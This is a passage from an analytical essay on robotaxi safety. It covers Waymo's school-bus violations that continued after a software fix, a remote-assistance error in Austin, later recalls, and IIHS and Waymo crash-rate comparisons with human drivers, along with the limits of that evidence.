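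The violations continued after the correction. Claims Journal reported that Austin's school district documented 19 and Atlanta's public schools six. The Robot Report cites a letter in which the Austin district complained that five incidents came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the correction was complete.

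Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the correction, but that doesn't show that the correction had no effect. The flawed release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period since then is much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next six, most would have come after the correction even though the monthly rate had halved. Outsiders can't calculate the actual rates because NHTSA's document marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The same article quotes Waymo's reply that its cars have "received no citations since March." Citations are an imperfect measure, since somebody has to notice a violation and issue one, and schools close for the summer.

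At least one later incident had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

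No correction to the car's predictions would have prevented this, because the car stopped, as it should have, and then accepted a wrong answer from a person. This supports the systems objection, since a company can fix the behavior model and the same violation can still happen another way. A better design might keep the car still when a remote answer conflicts with its sensor data, at least until a second person has checked.

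The school-bus case shows that a company can install an update quickly, test it itself and declare the problem solved while violations continue. The quick repairs by Cruise, Waymo and Zoox are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed that their engineers could represent the missing behavior. The verdicts on the towed pickup and the articulated bus depend slightly on that evidence, but those on Uber and Cruise's pedestrian crash don't.

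In late November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles twice on the same day, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall concerned 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. In response, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now, which a company can do even if its engineers don't yet know how to solve the problem. The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signaled them to.

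That last defect fits a pattern. Cruise's robotaxi, the Zoox beside the scooter rider, the Waymo above the cat and the cars at the school buses all stopped, then moved again when they should have waited. The software causes differed, but developers might have prevented each incident by requiring a separate check before the car started moving.

### How unusual the documented crashes are

Only a few robotaxi crashes have detailed public accounts, mostly because somebody died, a regulator intervened or a company filed a recall. These accounts are weak evidence of how often robotaxis crash.

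The best independent figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Over about 50 million miles, the cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). For injury crashes, the rates were 0.28 for the cars and 1.49 for human drivers, according to Auto Service World.

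These rates are based on few crashes. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that only 64 of the crashes counted. The cars' crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher. The data also end in December 2024, before the school-bus violations and the crash in Santa Monica.

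Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favorable. Over 270 million miles, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It reports 93 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, a reduction of 87 crashes, which implies that six or seven happened. Waymo makes these comparisons regardless of who was at fault, according to its June update (Waymo, 2026). Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

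Deaths are still too rare for a useful comparison with human drivers. Bauranov counts two in 200 million miles as of February 2026 and calls this somewhat better than the human record. At the national rate he gives, 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number is 2.2, so the difference is too small to show an improvement.

The institute found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they did cars with human drivers, which bears on the usable test. If cautious software braked for false alarms often enough to be dangerous, we would expect Waymo's cars to be rear-ended more often. Developers who argue that more caution was impractical in 2018 or 2023 may have had worse sensors and software, but Waymo's record shows that a cautious car need not be rear-ended more often.

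None of these sources gives the share of robotaxi crashes that involve a gap. The institute's researchers sorted crashes by who was responsible, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo's cars rarely instigated them. But sorting by responsibility can miss gaps. A count of who hit whom would classify the Geary Boulevard crash as human error, because the Prius hit the Cruise car. Police also found the Prius driver most at fault, yet Cruise's software had predicted the wrong move.

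A low crash rate does not overturn a verdict on a particular gap, because a company can be much safer than human drivers overall and still have left out something it could easily have included. Bauranov warns that comparing totals with human drivers can hide failures that only machines make, and driving away from an injured person may be one of them. The verdicts also do not show that robotaxis are dangerous. Uber and Cruise, which had the two worst crashes, no longer run these programs, and their record is little evidence of how safe Waymo is.

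The way cases come to light limits how far the verdicts generalize. Recall filings are a main source of cases, and companies usually file them once they have a remedy or expect to find one. Gaps that engineers know how to close are therefore more likely to become public than gaps that nobody can close. This may partly explain why nearly all the documented gaps pass the expressible test, so the result doesn't show that nearly all gaps in behavior models would pass.
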